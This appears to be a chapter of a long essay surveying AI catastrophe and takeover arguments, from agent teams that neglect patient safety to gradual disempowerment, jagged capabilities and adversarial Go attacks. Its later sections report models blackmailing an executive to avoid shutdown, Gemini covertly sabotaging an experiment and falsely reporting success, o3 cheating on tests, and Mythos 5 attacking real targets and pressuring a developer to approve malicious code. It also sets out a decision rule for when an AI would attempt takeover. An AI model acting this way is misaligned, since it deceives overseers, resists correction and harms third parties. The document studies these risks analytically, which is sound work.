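AI agents can also do harm while loyally cooperating with their users. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that all ran on the same model. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, including Mythos Preview, which is known for its hacking ability.

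In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. Nobody could do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to catch 95% of cases. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

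(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money. An agent working alone wrote the whole program. In the teams, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other. The researchers typically repeated each arrangement about 30 times.

Programs from Mythos Preview teams caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than programs from a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was 59 percentage points, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 points for Opus 4.6, and about 5 points or less for the two weakest models.

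Teams don't always become more dangerous as models improve. In another task, agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who see an emergency and leave it to others to help. Another Claude model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents led by about 24 points, which shrank to about 4 once the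 researchers allowed for these behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

Some obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having the agents review each other's work. In the best one, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought teams close to the single agents in nearly every case. The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as getting around sanctions. Opus 4.1 teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, and a similar remedy worked there too.

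The experiments covered only Claude models, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks with conflicting goals. They also treated the single agent's choice as the standard, though a hospital might prefer a different balance. Still, the teams' programs were more dangerous, even though no agent was trying to hurt a patient. Each coder mostly did its assigned part, which is usually what we want.

The results are also slightly relevant to Karnofsky's argument. These agents ran on the same model and had good reason to cooperate, yet they often neglected a goal they all knew about because it was nobody's job. AIs conspiring together could have the same problem, although they might avoid it by appointing a leader.

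### Machines in charge

An AI doesn't need to be good at escaping if people let it out. Sotala suggests they might do so to make money or keep up with competitors, because they believe the AI is safe, or because they think confining it is wrong. Criminals might also release one, as might someone who is dying and has little to lose. An AI can also be in control while officially only giving advice. If a company's AI adviser has never been wrong, few managers will risk their jobs by going against it.

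The computer scientist Mark Bishop thinks that limited machines are dangerous partly because they are limited. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he argues that computers will never have all the abilities of the human mind because they lack genuine understanding (as in Searle's Chinese room), consciousness and mathematical insight. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is strong evidence against the claim about mathematical insight, at least as a limit on what machines can prove.

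Bishop's warning doesn't depend on those reasons. He worries about weapons that can attack without a human decision. Two poorly designed systems facing each other could quickly turn a tense situation into a catastrophe, because neither understands the situation as a person would. A badly designed weapon may mistake a flock of birds on radar for an attack and fire at once, when a border guard might have waited a minute. The weapon on the other side will then face a real attack.

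Nuclear weapons leave even less time for a person to step in. Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer mistakes have been among the main causes of nuclear near misses, and that quick human intervention prevented war. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An AI doing his job would also need to recognize that the system could be wrong. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways AI in or around nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. They also consider swarms of autonomous weapons, which they say face practical barriers.

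Accidents can be worse when everyone relies on the same system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that institutions which share a model may all fail together. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use an AI that breaks down on one day in 1,000. If their systems are unrelated, about one hospital's AI breaks down each day, and neighbouring hospitals can take its patients. If they all use the same model with the same flaw, they may run without a breakdown for nearly three years and then all fail on the same day. The average number of breakdowns is the same, but no hospital can take another's patients.

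Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI catastrophes by how capable the AI is and by who or what causes them. They distinguish three main levels of AI:

| Level | What the AI can do | Examples of how it could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Excels at particular jobs but lacks general intelligence | Someone gives a robot army the wrong command; terrorists use AI to make a pathogen |
| Young | Slightly exceeds human ability and is improving itself | It stages a disaster so that its makers will release it |
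| Mature | Is superintelligent and already controls the Earth | It turns the planet into paperclips |

Harm from narrow AI mostly starts with people who make a mistake, launch an attack or take a risk for profit. Turchin and Denkenberger think that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help much here. They also doubt that narrow AI could easily cause extinction. A computer virus that uses some AI might damage the power grid or the water supply, but it would threaten everyone only if it affected nearly all computerized systems or if many such viruses struck at once. If the viruses appeared gradually, security companies would have time to prepare.

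### Handing over decisions

AI might also weaken a society over many years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which a very powerful AI suddenly causes a catastrophe, from *accumulative* risks, in which many smaller harms wear down a society until a further shock makes it collapse for good.

She illustrates this with an imaginary 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it hard to know what to believe. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a government will struggle to organize repairs after a blackout if nobody trusts it, and a long blackout gives people another reason to distrust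 it.

Karnofsky is much less worried about harms of this kind. He points out that civilization has come through world wars and drastic social change without seeming close to collapse. That is good evidence that societies can survive several crises at once. Kasirzadeh could answer that those societies didn't depend on computers for food, heating and money. But she doesn't say how much damage would be too much, and the hardest part of her case is showing that people could never rebuild.

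*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even while the economy is booming. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they can't run without people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns money doing work that somebody else needs. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

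If AI did most jobs, these ties would weaken. An AI wouldn't have to be smarter than the workers it replaced, since a company might choose it for being cheaper and able to run day and night. Companies that insisted on human managers could lose business to those that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. People might vote to protect their position, but the companies that gained from AI could spend their growing wealth on influencing politics.

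Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. People might live comfortably on investments or government payments but lose their say over what happens. Or they might become unable to afford land, energy and food because AI businesses could pay more. Neither outcome requires an AI to seek power, and each AI could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual AIs won't be enough.

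The argument depends on how much governments serve people only because they need them. Some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens' wishes. Norway is also rich in oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. Institutions can evidently outlast the economic need for them, at least for some decades.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both describe societies that slide towards disaster as each change reinforces the next, with hardly any opposition. He thinks this is implausible, because people respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour that a sound bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money, which causes it to fail. In the same way, people who expected AI to take their jobs or their votes might organize against it years before it could.

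Jedlička doesn't assume such a reaction would be peaceful or wise. He thinks the greatest disruption may come from people's expectations of advanced AI rather than from AI alone. His objection is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a violent struggle over AI could also be a catastrophe.

### What counts as losing control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that most writers on the subject never explain what control is. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to be able to choose and change goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do and act on it. They also need enough power to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of an organization need to work toward roughly the same goals.

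On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose a city relies on an AI to schedule its food deliveries and the AI breaks down. Residents can no longer reliably get food, but the AI isn't in control of anything. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence could cause a loss of control, and that this has been possible for a long time.

They are right, but partly because their definition is so broad. It covers a city that goes without deliveries for a week as well as a species that has lost its future. They acknowledge that control comes in different levels, and that losing it at a low level needn't mean losing it higher up. The city's council, for example, could still hire lorry drivers. Chin's earlier paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), treated gradual loss of control as a separate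 risk from the sudden kind. The gradual kind is unintentional and arises from many interacting parts, so finding one faulty machine would not be enough to stop it.

Sienicki and Sienicki are stricter about what counts as a permanent loss. They say that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower humanity, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the rules. They consider the loss permanent only when people have no realistic way to recover their influence.

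### Danger without a takeover

Sotala distinguishes two degrees of power that an AI might have. An AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term he takes from Bostrom, could dominate the world completely. An AI with a *major strategic advantage* could cause a catastrophe, which he defines as serious harm on a global scale with at least ten million deaths. Ten million is about one person in 800, so an AI could have a major strategic advantage and still be far from able to dominate the world.

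A major advantage is much easier to get, and it might be enough for some purposes, such as an attack meant only to protect the AI from a rival. Sotala adds that a catastrophe could leave governments too disorganized to control the next dangerous AI, so a lesser disaster might help bring about a takeover later.

If Karnofsky's army of copies won, that would be a full takeover. Bishop's weapons could kill millions of people without any machine gaining control of the future. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes might end civilization and shut down most of its computers, since data centres need electricity and repairs. These last two scenarios are reasons to fear AI of ordinary or poor ability, but they don't show that such an AI could rule us. Even if today's machines are too stupid to take over, they could still be dangerous.

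Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify, because people agree to each step and object only to the result. Suppose a country lets AI systems run its tax office, courts and police, and its parliament later votes to bring people back. If the change is slow and expensive but goes ahead, the country depended on AI but had not permanently lost control. If nobody remembers how to do the work, the country may have lost control even though no AI system resists. If the systems block the vote or refuse to carry it out, and people can't override them, they have taken over, at least in that country. None of these outcomes requires AI systems smarter than the officials they replaced.

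## Systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others

In November 2026, AI could help to prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859, yet the best models still sometimes miscounted objects in a picture. Researchers call this uneven ability "jagged". A fictional AI that is brilliant but blunders is therefore less absurd than critics suppose, because a real system can be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Uneven ability also makes an AI's danger harder to judge, since a plan to take over might depend mostly on tasks it does well or mostly on tasks it does badly.

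### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a second program, the adversary, that was trained to beat KataGo by playing against it repeatedly. The adversary learned from these games, while KataGo stayed the same. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

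The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save its stones. KataGo plays better with more "visits" per move, roughly the number of positions it examines, but the adversary can beat it even at ten million. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use this attack by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the weakness wasn't peculiar to KataGo.

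KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained the old adversary further, and it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. After the developer added positions from the new attacks, the researchers produced another adversary, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. They concluded that the extra training had made attacks harder, and perhaps reduced the range of attacks that work, but had not removed the weakness. The rings had slightly different shapes each time, and a human player can easily handle all of them.

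KataGo only plays Go, yet it makes this blunder, so even a machine's speciality can contain a gap that a beginner would spot. But the researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, and it doesn't change its approach after a defeat. A film's heroes usually get one attempt. The experiments make it easier to believe that Skynet could lose a battle foolishly, but not that it would go on fighting badly for thirty years.

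### Hard proofs and easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test made up of questions that most people find easy, was published four days after the announcement that Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

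The Google researchers wrote new questions and tried each one four times on five models. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and reviewers agreed that it was easy to explain, that people could answer it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd. Each remaining question became the first in a "family" of four similar ones. The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families.

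Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A model passed a family of questions only if it answered every variant correctly on every repeated try. The same five models passed 86% of the families on average, and the weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison passed about 19%.

Each family of questions called for 16 answers, four tries at each of four questions. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get all 16 right in only about 61% of families (0.97^16). The best models did much better than that, so although some of their mistakes are random, others must cluster in particular families. Most of these weak spots involve vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with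 text.

These percentages don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong. People also make mistakes, especially when they have to answer 16 similar questions. But almost anyone can count mugs, so the failures are still striking beside the year's mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a family of related functions. Few people can follow even the statement of that hypothesis. They also cite AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions.

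Performance is also uneven outside mathematics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of general ability.

### Scattered mistakes and steady ones

A machine that makes many mistakes may be especially dangerous if its mistakes all favour the same outcome. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the story of the paperclip maximizer assumes a "supercoherent" machine that pursues a single wrong goal. He wrote that humans, though apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, are "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour, and suggested that very intelligent machines might be too.

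He later tested the idea with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. *Bias* is how far its average answer is from the right one. *Variance* is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. In the simplest version,

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error.

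Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 13 every time has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error is 9 and its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7, 10 and 13 is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is (9 + 0 + 9) ÷ 3 = 6 and its incoherence is 1. A model that answers 11, 13 and 15 has a bias of 3 and a variance of about 2.7, which gives an incoherence of 0.23. The paper uses a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

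The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about the models' attitudes to things like being switched off. In every setting, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered.

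Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. On easy questions, the remaining mistakes became more consistent as the models grew, while on the hardest questions they became slightly more scattered, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned where the program was heading sooner than they learned to move there reliably.

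Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily. In a blog post about their paper, they imagined an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. If they are right, an AI that acquired a bad goal by accident would have trouble taking over the world, because it might abandon the goal halfway through and its copies might pursue different ones.

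The paper makes an exception for wrong goals learned in training. Variance and other errors may shrink as models improve, but a model that learns such a goal well will keep pursuing it. When o3 cheated on METR's programming tasks, it was probably doing something that training had rewarded. Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on this kind of error more important.

The paper's critics mostly object to its definition of incoherence. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, asks readers to imagine a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model is almost perfectly incoherent by the paper's definition, because nearly all of its error is variance, but it hardly makes any errors. He isn't reassured that such a model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. He also thinks that larger models were equally or more coherent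 in most of the experiments, and that we can't learn much about superintelligence from any of these results.

In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers apologized for the blog post, which the team had written in a hurry, and said they had revised it to make clear that the measure covers only how errors divide between bias and variance. He defended the paper itself, writing that the link between longer tasks and incoherence is "extremely robust" and that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. He also said he would prefer RobertM's imaginary model to one with the same error and a large bias, because any wrong goals it pursued would at least vary from one copy to another.

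*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the link. A short argument might plausibly support only one or two answers to a question, while a long one could support any of them. If so, longer reasoning would produce more varied answers because of the nature of the questions, regardless of the model.

RobertM's objection is convincing about superintelligence. A large army can defeat a small one even if many of its units go the wrong way. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly suggests that high intelligence could make up for low coherence. The experiments also can't rule out a machine that hides its goal, because it would give the right answers until it had a chance to act. But they are evidence against the idea that any model will come to pursue one goal tirelessly just by growing larger.

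### Why long plans need reliability

Small error rates add up over a long plan. If a plan has 100 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and one failure ruins everything, the plan succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-step plan (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). It has an even chance of completing about 693 steps, compared with about 69 for an agent that is 99% reliable. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore lets an agent attempt plans about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

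Most real plans are less fragile, because people notice and fix their mistakes. A burglar who brings the wrong key can go home and fetch the right one. If an agent notices and fixes a fraction *r* of its mistakes, a step that works on the first try 99% of the time eventually succeeds with probability 1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*).

| Mistakes repaired | Steps that end well | Chance of completing 100 steps |
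|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Half | 99.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% |

An agent that fixes nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many.

The Riemann proof is an extreme example of what checking can do. If each of its 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and nobody checked them, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million. Lean checked the proof, so Claude could try again whenever it made a mistake.

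A plan in the outside world has no equivalent of Lean to check it, and some steps allow only one attempt. For example, an agent can't unsend a message to the wrong general. Suppose ten of the 100 steps allow only one attempt, and the agent can repair 90% of its mistakes in the others. Its chance of success is then 0.99^10 × 0.999^90, or about 83%, compared with 90% if it could repair mistakes at the same rate in every step.

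Another way to reduce errors is to ask several copies and follow the majority. If three copies are each wrong 1% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. A hundred such votes would all be right about 97% of the time. Hägele and colleagues tried a version of this with OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers to each science question. As they expected, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Voting can't correct a mistake that every copy makes, so three copies of KataGo would probably all lose to the same ring attack.

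### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures difficulty and reliability together with a *time horizon*, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve has roughly this form:

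chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent can keep running. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

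*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave the first estimates, putting o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which the researchers attributed mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, a rate at which horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

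If the new trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in just under two years. Such forecasts are hard to get right. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used to count AI workers, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. She later reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and called her forecasts much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, although the harder tasks make the comparison rough.

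The exact figures are uncertain partly because few tasks are that long and few people have completed them. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR estimated that errors in the human times could be inflating the leading models' 50% horizons. Correcting them might lower the horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. None of his variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, so the growth rate is more certain than the number of hours.

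A success rate of 50% is also far too low for many purposes. If *b* were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Failures aren't spread evenly either. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. Trying again could help only with the remaining tasks. If an agent's plan included a step it always failed at, it would need a way around that step, however many copies it had.

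METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November study also included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had reached a similar view in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026). It considered the model a large step forward on checkable tasks but probably unable to automate AI research completely.

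*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Forecasts extrapolated from METR's results put the length of task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate at 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Everyday work at these companies is messier than a benchmark, and a takeover would presumably be even messier.

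### Whether weak spots would stop a takeover

Uneven ability supports two opposite conclusions. One is that an AI's plan would sooner or later fail at a step the AI couldn't do. The other is that an AI could succeed despite its weaknesses if it was strong enough in a few dangerous areas.

The Go experiments are good evidence that a weak opponent can exploit a gap in a much stronger one's abilities. People defending themselves against an AI could search for such gaps in advance, particularly if they had a copy to practise on. But a gap protects people only if the AI has to do the thing it's bad at. An AI that can't count mugs may have trouble controlling robots in a cluttered factory, but its poor vision would matter much less if it was breaking into a computer network through text commands. It might also get help with its weak points by using another program or paying a person.

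How much reliability matters also depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose an AI has only a 1% chance of breaking into any given company's network. If it can try 500 companies and failed attempts have no consequences for it, it has a 99% chance of getting into at least one. Such an AI would be dangerous even though it would be far too unreliable to employ. A 1% chance would be very poor for a plan that allowed only one attempt, such as seizing a country's missiles before anyone could respond.

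Strength in a few areas is therefore more worrying as a cause of catastrophes than of takeovers. Someone who wants to cripple hospitals needs an attack to work only once, and can supply the judgement that the AI lacks. An AI trying to take over on its own would have to get many different things right over months or years, including some that require judgement, and recover from its mistakes while people tried to stop it. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is much worse at this than at mathematics or hacking. That is a reason to think today's models couldn't take over, but these weaknesses may not last.

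SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, shows how quickly such a gap can close. Its makers designed it so that people with only a high-school education would beat every model. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and for a while the best model was Claude Fable, with 81.9%. The test's website used to say that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" the leading models on it, but its makers have now crossed out those two words.

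## Whether weaker AIs would act too early and be caught

An AI that was good at hacking but poor at judgement might try to take over before it could win. People would probably catch it, find out what had gone wrong and prepare for the next one. An AI that waited until it was strong enough would give them no such warning, so their chance to prepare depends on which kind comes first.

### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

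Bostrom called the patient strategy a *treacherous turn*. A misaligned AI cooperates while people can still switch it off or change its goals, and pursues its own goals once they can't. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith explains this by instrumental convergence, since hiding a motive helps with almost any goal that other people would object to. He contrasts such AIs with planes, which "aren't trying to deceive you about when they will crash." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the example of King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how much each daughter said she loved him. Two of them flattered him until they had the land.

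The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued against this in 2016, according to LessWrong's page *Treacherous Turn*. He thought a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". Other writers developed his argument into a prediction called the *sordid stumble*, that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it can hide them. Armstrong and a co-author describe how this might happen. The AI learns about people gradually and at some point tries to lie to them, but it lies badly because it is inexperienced, so they notice and raise the alarm.

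Goertzel expected AIs to end up with human values. The sordid stumble is the less hopeful prediction that some won't, but that we will find out in time. An AI that misbehaves clumsily is evidence for this prediction, but hardly for Goertzel's view.

Armstrong and his co-author doubt that an AI must tell a clumsy first lie. They imagine a company that trains an AI to pick unbiased news stories and rewards it whenever a reader labels a story "unbiased". From the first day, the AI is learning to please biased readers. It may discover that one blatantly slanted story makes the next twenty look fair, and then learn which slanted story works on which reader. Nobody notices what it is learning because there is no moment when it starts lying.

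One reader replied that the developers could put such an AI in a toy world full of simulated people, where it would either manipulate them and get caught or have to hold back on purpose. That seems a good answer as long as the AI can't tell the toy world from the real one.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn in simple agents that learned by trial and error in a small simulated environment. The environment included an observer, and agents could earn more reward by behaving well at first and badly later. No agent learned to do this by itself, though the researchers could easily plant similar behaviour by tampering with the training data. The incentive to deceive was evidently not enough for these agents, but they had learned only from their own attempts, whereas a language model has been trained on many descriptions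 of the strategy.

### When an attempt is worth making

A simple rule shows when an AI would stop waiting. It gains by trying to take over if

*p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure) > value of waiting,

where *p* is its chance of success. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, failure 0 and waiting 0.3. The left side is then simply *p*, so the AI tries once *p* passes 0.3.

It will try sooner if it expects its makers to replace it. If there is an even chance of this, and being replaced is worth nothing to it, waiting is worth only 0.15. Failure may also be worse than nothing, for example if a failed attempt led people to stop building AIs with similar goals. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the threshold can move:

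| The AI's situation | Value of failure | Value of waiting | It tries once *p* passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement expected | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Even chance of replacement | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Certain replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure would ruin its other hopes | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.53 |

Waiting is valuable mainly because the AI may have a better chance of success later. Suppose its chance is 30% today and would be 60% next year. If it has a 70% chance of still being in use next year, waiting gives it a 42% chance of success overall (0.7 × 0.6), so it waits. It tries today if its chance of still being in use is only 40%, because waiting would then lower its overall chance of success to 24%.

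Companies now replace their models every few months, which should make early attempts more common, because an AI that waits may be replaced before it can act. An AI that acted with a 15% chance of success would usually fail and give people a warning, but the first attempt could succeed. An AI might also wait if it expected the next model to share its goals.

The rule assumes an AI with one stable set of goals that lets it compare every outcome and makes it care today about what happens next year. The AI also has to estimate *p*. KataGo, the Go program, can misjudge a position until its stones are lost, and an AI that overrated its chances in the same way would act too early. An AI with scattered, inconsistent errors might drop its plan halfway. A model that cheats on a programming test because training rewarded cheating may not be weighing outcomes at all.

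### Blackmail at an imaginary company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* is the best-known test of how models react to replacement. The researchers gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned from the emails that the company was about to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It threatened to expose him. The Jerusalem Post reports misconduct in up to 96% of the tested scenarios and similar behaviour in other companies' models.

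This is roughly what the decision rule predicts for an AI that is certain to be replaced, because it has nothing to lose. But the researchers arranged the story so that blackmail was an obvious way out, and they supplied the secret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which scientists often read too much into striking anecdotes.

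The models may also have noticed that the story was made up. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it decided it was a test. By October 2025, this problem had made the original scenarios nearly useless for newer models. Anthropic didn't report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, as Willison (2025) noted, and the company no longer trusted the scenarios to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

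*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), better shows how well models hide things. In one scenario, an AI works as a research agent on a fictional project to remove a model's capacity for introspection. The AI has objected, but the project leader has overruled it and restricted where it can post. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another AI sorted the results.

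Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, hid an unauthorized action once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, although many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, interfered in 13 of its 20 runs and told the team each time.

In one of the covert runs, Gemini quietly made the experiment ineffective and reported that it had succeeded. The deception came to light only because the project leader then asked a few direct questions about what had been run. Gemini admitted everything, including that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection. This is close to a sordid stumble, since the model was willing to deceive its team but couldn't keep up the deception under questioning.

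Lynch and colleagues warn that they looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some. The rates therefore don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary work, and 20 runs are too few to rank the models.

### Real targets

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious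 code.

AISI's researchers rebuilt the exercise as a safe simulation to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on bad arguments, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. "It thought it was a test" is a poor excuse, since the model seems to have reached that conclusion partly because it was convenient.

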